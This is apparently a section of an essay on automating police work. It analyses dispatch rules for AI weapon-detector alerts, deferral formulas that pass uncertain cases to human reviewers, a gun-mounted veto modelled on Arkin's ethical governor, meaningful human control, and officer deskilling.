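### Stakes that depend on where an output goes

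Rules for police AI commonly demand extra care for "high-stakes" uses and less for routine ones. Relins and Birks argue that nobody can reliably sort tools this way in advance:

1. Police use the same output in many decisions, some trivial and some serious.
2. Whoever classifies the tool cannot foresee all of those decisions.
3. The stakes therefore depend on where the output travels within the organisation, not on the tool.

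One of their examples is an AI summary of an incident report, which a supervisor might read to decide whether a vulnerable person needs protection, even though it looks like a way to save paperwork. They add that many small uses of AI can together have more influence than one conspicuous use, because the small uses shape what the whole police force believes and remembers. They suggest treating policing itself as high-stakes.

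Though Relins and Birks write about general-purpose models, this argument applies equally to simpler tools. An unpaid toll usually leads to a bill in the post, but when the toll violations on Ashtian Barnes's car went out over police radio, they led to a roadside stop and Barnes's death. The toll record could have been accurate in both cases.

Weapon detectors in two neighbouring school systems show the same thing. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports on scanners from another company, Evolv, at 27 high schools in Baltimore City. About 14,000 students pass through them each morning and roughly 30% set off an alert, usually because of a laptop or a drink container. That is about 4,200 alerts a day, and the schools found no weapons in the previous school year. By that measure the scanners look much less reliable than Omnilert, but an alert at the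 door can end with a bag search, whereas Omnilert's mistake ended with guns pointed at children.

The argument is a serious problem for any compromise that only lists which tools police may automate. A list could class a camera that detects guns as routine detection, since the camera cannot shoot anyone. The camera would then need only light oversight, even though its output can send armed officers to a person and lead them to believe that person has a gun.

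However, the second premise is too pessimistic, because an organisation has some control over where its information goes. A city can forbid its toll office from sending unpaid bills to patrol cars, and a school can decide who receives a gun alert. Some leaks cannot be prevented, as the principal's screenshot showed, but officials can ask in advance whether an output could reach an armed officer and what the officer would then be told.

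### Checking before officers draw their guns

The main reply to Relins and Birks is that a dispatcher could pass on the tool's error rate along with the alert. "Software flagged an object in a student's hand, and fewer than one in 100 of these alerts have needed police" would prepare an officer very differently from "a suspicious person with a weapon".

Police would have to measure the share of alerts that are true in the place where they use the detector, because it depends on how many people there have guns. In the illustrative example, 9% of alerts are true when one person in a million has a gun. If 100 in a million had guns, about 90% of the same detector's alerts would be true. A patrol officer could therefore learn little from a maker's test result about whether an alert is true. Police would need to record what they found after each alert and update the figure.

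Dispatch rules can do more than a warning can. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the Kenwood students, sets out several in *Omnilert*. A cancellation would appear automatically in the dispatch system, and a dispatcher would have to check an alert's status before sending anyone. At Kenwood, the dispatcher would have found that the alert had been cancelled about 15 minutes earlier. Officers would also learn that the call came from an AI alert, and the alert alone would not justify a stop or search.

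These rules would not help when the reviewers are wrong. *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* (Jacobs) describes a system made by ZeroEyes, whose analysts check each image before they notify a school or the police. The school still went into lockdown, and police came. Better confirmation would be new evidence, such as a view from another camera or a call to a teacher who can see the student.

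A rule could also require officers to confirm the threat for themselves before they point a gun at anyone. But some alerts are true, and an officer who waits for a better look may give a gunman time to start shooting, or may be the first person shot. That risk is a strong reason not to wait when a witness has reported gunfire, but a weaker one when the only evidence is a camera alert and the picture shows teenagers waiting for a lift. Officers can often look from behind a car or a wall, and at Kenwood, if the lawsuit's claims are true, they could have started by checking the photograph they already had.

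Written rules are not enough on their own. Under the county's procedure, a cancelled alert required no further action, and Baltimore County Public Schools said administrators such as the principal received alerts only to keep them informed. The inspector general recommended training twice a year, a review of how many people receive alerts, and a switch from text messages to Omnilert's app. A status check in the dispatch system would be more dependable, because it would work even if a principal forgot the training or missed a message.

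The check would need an exception, since reviewers sometimes cancel true alerts. In the illustrative example, they would cancel about two true alerts every 100 days. The Lawyers' Committee would let designated reviewers agree to override a cancellation, which makes sense when someone is only looking at the old picture again. But if a teacher then sees the gun and calls, the dispatcher should treat the call as a new report and send officers at once.

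## Can the work be divided so that both aims are met?

Safer dispatch rules can keep some false alarms away from armed officers, but a police force still has to choose which decisions to automate. It could sort decisions by how much harm they can do, or by the machine's confidence score. It could let a machine block an officer's shot but never fire one. Or legislators and police commanders could exercise human judgement beforehand by setting limits on what the machine can do.

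### Machines for fines, officers for force

Under the simplest division, software issues speeding tickets and toll bills and searches camera footage, while people make every decision about force. Sinclair (2018), in *Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms*, suggests giving American police robots less autonomy as the force they can use becomes more lethal. A remotely piloted or semi-autonomous robot on patrol with a human partner could use any force, including deadly force. A fully autonomous robot could probably use less-lethal weapons if it worked alongside a person, but it should not carry weapons that exist only to kill. Sinclair would also apply strict civil liability, which requires no proof of fault, to lethal errors by autonomous devices.

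This division keeps the best-supported uses of automation and spares some drivers an encounter with an armed officer, without automating any use of force.

The hard cases fall between issuing a fine and killing someone. Sinclair classes weapons by their intended effect, but a weapon that is not intended to kill can still do so. If one electric shock in 500 were fatal, an autonomous robot that gave 1,000 shocks would kill about two people without anyone having decided that they should die. A city could avoid this by leaving all use of force to humans, but it would then have to define force. Isaacs and colleagues report that in 2016 the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department used a robot to disarm a barricaded hostage-taker. Taking away a gun may save the life of the person holding it, so a sensible definition would depend on the injury a robot is likely to cause.

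Searches are also hard to classify, because software can search footage without touching anyone, while an officer searching for a weapon on the street has to detain somebody. Even a camera search can lead to an armed stop, as it did at Kenwood High School. The division is safest when the machine's decision leads only to a letter. In other cases, a city has to control where the output goes as well as what the machine may do.

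### Passing uncertain cases to a person

Police could instead divide individual cases, with the machine keeping those it handles well and passing the rest to a person. Research on this approach goes back to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on the trade-off between errors and refusals to answer, as *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) recounts. Chow's reject rule gives each refusal a fixed cost, c, on a scale where a wrong answer costs 1. The machine refuses to answer when

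1 − P(best answer) > c.

If c is 0.1, the machine answers only when it is at least 90% sure.

Chow's rule takes no account of how good the person who receives the case is. Later methods, known as "learning to defer", do. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with first framing the problem this way. Designers train the system on past cases for which they have both the right answer and the person's answer, so that it can estimate which of the two is more likely to be wrong about a new case. The case should go to a person only when

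person's expected error cost + cost of delay < machine's expected error cost.

If all errors are equally bad, a machine with only 60% confidence should decide a case itself rather than pass it to a person who would get it right half the time.

In an illustrative dispatch example, a camera reports a possible gun, and there is a 1% chance of a real threat. Missing a real threat counts as a loss of 200, sending armed officers to a harmless person as a loss of 1, and waiting for a reviewer as a loss of 0.3. The table shows the average loss per alert. Both reviewers miss 5% of real threats, but they differ in how often they send officers to harmless people.

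| Who decides | Missed threats | Needless armed responses | Delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine ignores the alert | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Machine sends officers | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Reviewer who wrongly sends officers in 10% of harmless cases | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Reviewer who wrongly sends officers in 90% of harmless cases | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 1.29 |

The machine's best choice is to send officers, with a loss of 0.99. The careful reviewer cuts that loss by about half. The reviewer who approves nearly everything increases it, because the police have to wait for a review that rarely changes the decision. With these figures, review is worthwhile only if the reviewer wrongly sends officers in fewer than about 60% of harmless cases.

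The best division also depends on how likely the threat is. With the careful reviewer, the machine should ignore alerts that have less than about a 0.2% chance of being real, pass those between 0.2% and 5.5% to the reviewer, and send officers at once to any above 5.5%. People would review alerts that were probably false, while the machine alone sent officers to the scenes most likely to be dangerous. That can work for dispatch, because the officers still have to judge the situation when they arrive. If decisions to shoot were divided the same way, the machine would act alone in the cases where it calculated the highest probability that killing was justified.

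Police would also struggle to get reliable figures. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* notes that studies of these methods generally assume the necessary answers and costs are available. Officers who respond to an alert usually find out whether there was a gun, but when a reviewer cancels an alert, often nobody checks, so missed threats are hard to count. The machine's probabilities must also be accurate, unlike the "100 percent" match in Reno.

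A city might try to extend the formula to shootings by adding a penalty for the moral objection whenever the machine would kill. Suppose that in some kind of encounter an officer's errors would cause an expected 0.4 wrongful deaths, the machine's errors would cause 0.1, and the penalty is equivalent to 0.2. The machine's total is 0.3, which is lower than the officer's, so the formula assigns it the decision. Anyone who thinks that a machine must never kill would reject that result. A larger penalty would increase the number of lives the machine had to save before it could fire, but it still would not forbid the machine to kill.

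Giving machine killing an infinite penalty doesn't solve the problem, because the formula would then rate every plan with any chance of it equally badly, whether the chance was one in a million or one in two. A moral bar has to be applied before the calculation, by removing "the machine fires" from the list of options. The formula can then divide up the remaining decisions. A finite penalty suits only people who would accept machine killing if it saved enough lives.

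### A machine that can block a shot but never fire one

A one-way veto builds that prohibition into the weapon. The machine can block an officer's shot but cannot fire on its own, so police kill no one unless an officer has chosen to shoot.

The idea draws on the "ethical governor", a prototype that Ronald Arkin's laboratory built for simulated military drones. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. It converts sensor data into statements such as "the target is near a cultural landmark" and checks them against coded rules. It blocks any attack that a rule prohibits or that no rule requires. Otherwise, it searches for the weapon and release point that would do the least collateral damage, and blocks the attack if that damage would still be too great for the target's importance.

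In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral and prepared to attack, but the governor stopped it because the cemetery was a protected site. In another, the governor approved an attack on a convoy that spared a hospital and a block of flats but might have killed people in a taxi.

Arkin's governor is therefore more than a veto, because it also approves attacks the drone proposes and decides how to carry them out. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose a purer veto, a simple device in the weapon that can refuse a human order to strike if it unexpectedly detects a protected symbol, a protected site or a sign of surrender. It would follow a few fixed rules and interpret little, so they expect it to introduce fewer fatal errors than a machine that reasons about everything ethics permits.

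Arkin told Robohub that the governor's architecture should work outside the military, and the laboratory has developed a version for health care. A narrow veto could stop a police gun from firing at someone lying face down with empty hands, or when another officer is in the line of fire. A rule against shooting an apparently unarmed person who is moving away would have blocked the shot that killed Edward Garner. A veto would have been less useful when Amadou Diallo reached into a pocket, because a camera on a gun cannot show what is inside a pocket.

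Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, want AI to control whether guns can fire, including those of the police. They ran two simple simulations. In one, the software locks an attacker's gun, and in the other, it lets police shoot the attacker. Before allowing a shot, the software must establish what the shooter intends and check several moral conditions, including that the shot does enough good and is unavoidable. One condition forbids using a harm as the means to a good end, which is hard to reconcile with an officer wounding an attacker to stop him.

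On a laptop, the software took less than a second to prove that it must lock the attacker's gun and three seconds to prove that it must not lock the officer's. A man running at four metres a second covers 12 metres in three seconds. Faster computers would shorten the wait, but designers would still have to choose whether the gun fires or stays locked while the software is working. The simulations also do not estimate how often the software would wrongly lock a defender's gun.

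That rate largely determines whether a veto saves lives. In a hypothetical city, officers try to shoot 100 people a year, of whom ten are harmless and 90 are attackers. Every shot would kill. A veto blocks six of the ten wrongful shots. It also blocks 5% of the justified shots, or four or five a year, and an innocent person dies in half of those cases. The veto prevents six wrongful deaths and causes about two, so it saves nearly four innocent lives overall. If it blocked 15% of the justified shots, nearly seven innocent people would die as a result, more than the six it saved.

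These calculations assume the veto does not change how officers behave. An officer who expects the gun to block a bad shot may pull the trigger sooner. If officers tried to shoot 25 harmless people a year instead of ten, a veto that blocked 60% of those shots would still leave ten dead, as many as without the veto.

Attackers could also exploit the veto. Galliott and Scholz consider that fighters might display a Red Cross symbol for protection. An attacker facing police could raise empty hands to lock an officer's gun and then reach for a weapon. The gun could unlock when the hands moved, but only if the software noticed in time. Image software can also make strange mistakes. Galliott and Scholz cite an experiment in which small markings made software read stop signs as speed-limit signs every time. Other researchers, however, found that a more complete detection system recognised the signs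 correctly.

An override would protect officers from some of these failures, but it would weaken the veto and take time. Police could discourage misuse by reviewing every override. The science writer Paul Hyman reports that Arkin's military design would send a message to lawyers for review afterwards, which Arkin hoped would discourage soldiers from attacking illegally.

Most moral objections to machine killing do not apply to a machine that can only veto an officer's shot, because the officer can still show mercy, answer for shooting someone or refuse an order to fire on a crowd. But if the veto wrongly stops an officer from saving someone, there may be nobody to blame, so the responsibility gap remains for people the police fail to defend.

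### Human judgement made in advance

A person may also be able to control a machine by deciding beforehand what it can do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that control in the moral sense does not require someone to direct each action as it happens. They give two necessary conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the relevant people. If those facts or reasons were different, it would act differently.
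- **Tracing:** at least one person who helps design or use the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may hold them responsible for those effects.

A machine can fail the tracking condition while appearing accurate. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe image software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A threat detector that had learned to associate danger with hoods or dark streets could do well in tests and fail in the same way.

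A school robot whose limits a city council sets by public vote illustrates how these conditions would apply. The council allows the robot to spray pepper gel at anyone firing a gun in the building and forbids it to use force in any other case. If a teacher shoots back at an attacker, the wording of the rule allows the robot to spray the teacher. Doing so would follow the robot's immediate instruction but defeat the council's deeper aim of protecting the children. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness, since a system can track immediate reasons perfectly while failing to track more distant ones.

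To meet the tracing condition, the city would need a particular person, such as a police commander, who both knew how the robot could fail and accepted responsibility for switching it on. It would not be enough for one person to have the knowledge and another to accept the responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a military case in which programmers know a weapon's limits but expect commanders to take responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Finding the right person may take some work. The University of Tübingen's *Human(s) in the loop(s)*, which draws partly on interviews with German police investigators and data analysts, treats identifying the people in the loop as a task in itself.

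This design lets a machine act without delay and lets the public debate its limits before anyone gets hurt. Officials can also make the machine's task easier by changing where it works. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for driverless cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. Police could likewise restrict a robot to buildings that everyone except the suspect has left. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) also extends control to the review phase, so a council could examine each use of the robot and amend the rule.

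Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals. A machine that shot Edward Garner under the old Tennessee statute would have tracked the legislators' reasons, and it could have met both conditions for such control if someone had understood the machine and accepted responsibility.

People also disagree about whether earlier judgement can ever be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that Asaro and others require an operator to decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Roorda thinks that commanders can keep control of autonomous weapons by following proper targeting procedures beforehand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that deciding in advance does not rule out control, but they doubt that present procedures would give commanders enough understanding of such weapons.

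For a speeding fine, judgement made when the rule is written can usually replace judgement of each case, with appeals for the exceptions. A public rule on killing is much harder to write. If it uses only terms that sensors can check, the machine will sometimes kill people whom the legislators would have spared, like the deaf man who wanted the shopkeeper's help. If the rule instead says that the machine may fire only when nothing else would save a life, the machine has to judge whether that is true, and no person will have decided that the legislators' standard applies to the person it shoots.

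A good enough machine might still apply such an open rule well and meet both conditions. That would address part of the worry about responsibility, because a known person would have understood the machine and agreed to answer for it. However, *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* raises a doubt here too. If the moral reasons the machine tracks are reasons for everyone, tracking them does not show whose control the machine is under. Heyns's objection to deciding in the abstract who may die would still apply.

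### Less practice for the hardest decisions

Each of these designs could make people worse at the decisions they keep. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as one of the "ironies of automation". Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. The remaining tasks are often the hardest, and people have less practice for them because the machine does the routine work.

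Joh makes a related argument about the police in *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police*. Deskilling happens when machines do so much of a job that workers lose their skills and fail to learn new ones. Joh's example is a metalworker who becomes a machine operator and gradually loses technical knowledge of the craft. Police already use software to identify suspicious behaviour, which Joh calls perhaps the key police skill. Machines could also take over traffic enforcement, paperwork and the transport of people under arrest.

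Officers would lose little practice at shooting, since only 27% of American officers in a survey that Joh cites said they had ever fired their service weapon on the job. But they would lose ordinary conversations with drivers, quarrelling neighbours and people in distress. Those conversations probably teach officers how frightened or confused people behave and how to calm them, which are the skills most likely to prevent a shooting. Joh adds that routine contact can build public trust. An officer who met people only after a machine had reported a threat might also come to expect danger everywhere.

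Dividing cases by confidence could speed up the loss of skill. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) shows how the deferral rule changes when a person's reliability varies over time. The system has to compare the machine's risk of error with the person's current risk, not their risk when the system was introduced. If reviewers get worse through lack of practice, the rule sends them fewer cases, and they get even less practice. Each step lowers the expected risk of error in the next decision, but the police could end up with nobody able to check the machine.

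Other designs carry similar risks. Galliott and Scholz warn that people who rely on sophisticated systems for difficult decisions may lose their skill at making moral decisions, which would make it hard to return to human judgement if the system failed. Officers with a veto on their guns could come to depend on it in this way. A commander who had never handled an armed stand-off might also find it hard to spot gaps in a robot's rules.

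Some loss of skill may be worth accepting. If automation halved the number of encounters that could turn deadly, and officers made fatal mistakes 50% more often in the remaining ones, wrongful killings would still fall by a quarter. They would rise only if the error rate more than doubled.

Judges may also need to adjust how much they defer to police. American courts defer partly because of officers' training and experience. In the 1968 case *Terry v. Ohio*, which allowed officers to stop and frisk people on reasonable suspicion, the Supreme Court referred to the officer's 30 years of experience detecting thieves. Joh argues that this reason for deference weakens if machines do the work that used to give officers their expertise.

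Police can answer that training can replace lost practice, much as airline pilots rehearse emergencies in simulators. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also call for new training for people who use autonomous systems and suggest new licensing for users of automated cars. A police force could require officers to pass a yearly test in realistic scenarios before they carry a gun or review a machine's alerts.

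Automation could free time for training. Joh notes that paperwork after an arrest can take several hours of an officer's shift. If software saved each officer two hours a week and half of that went to training, each officer would get about 50 more hours of it a year. The training would have to be realistic and frequent, since the benefit of practising Correll and colleagues' shooting game wore off within two days.

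Training is a poor substitute for everyday contact with the public. To preserve some of it, a police force could give officers a random share of routine work, such as one in ten non-emergency calls, even where software could do it. This would also provide the up-to-date comparison of officers and software that the deferral rule requires. Some callers would wait longer, and the force would have to keep enough officers to do the work. Joh expects tight budgets to push departments towards more machines and fewer officers.
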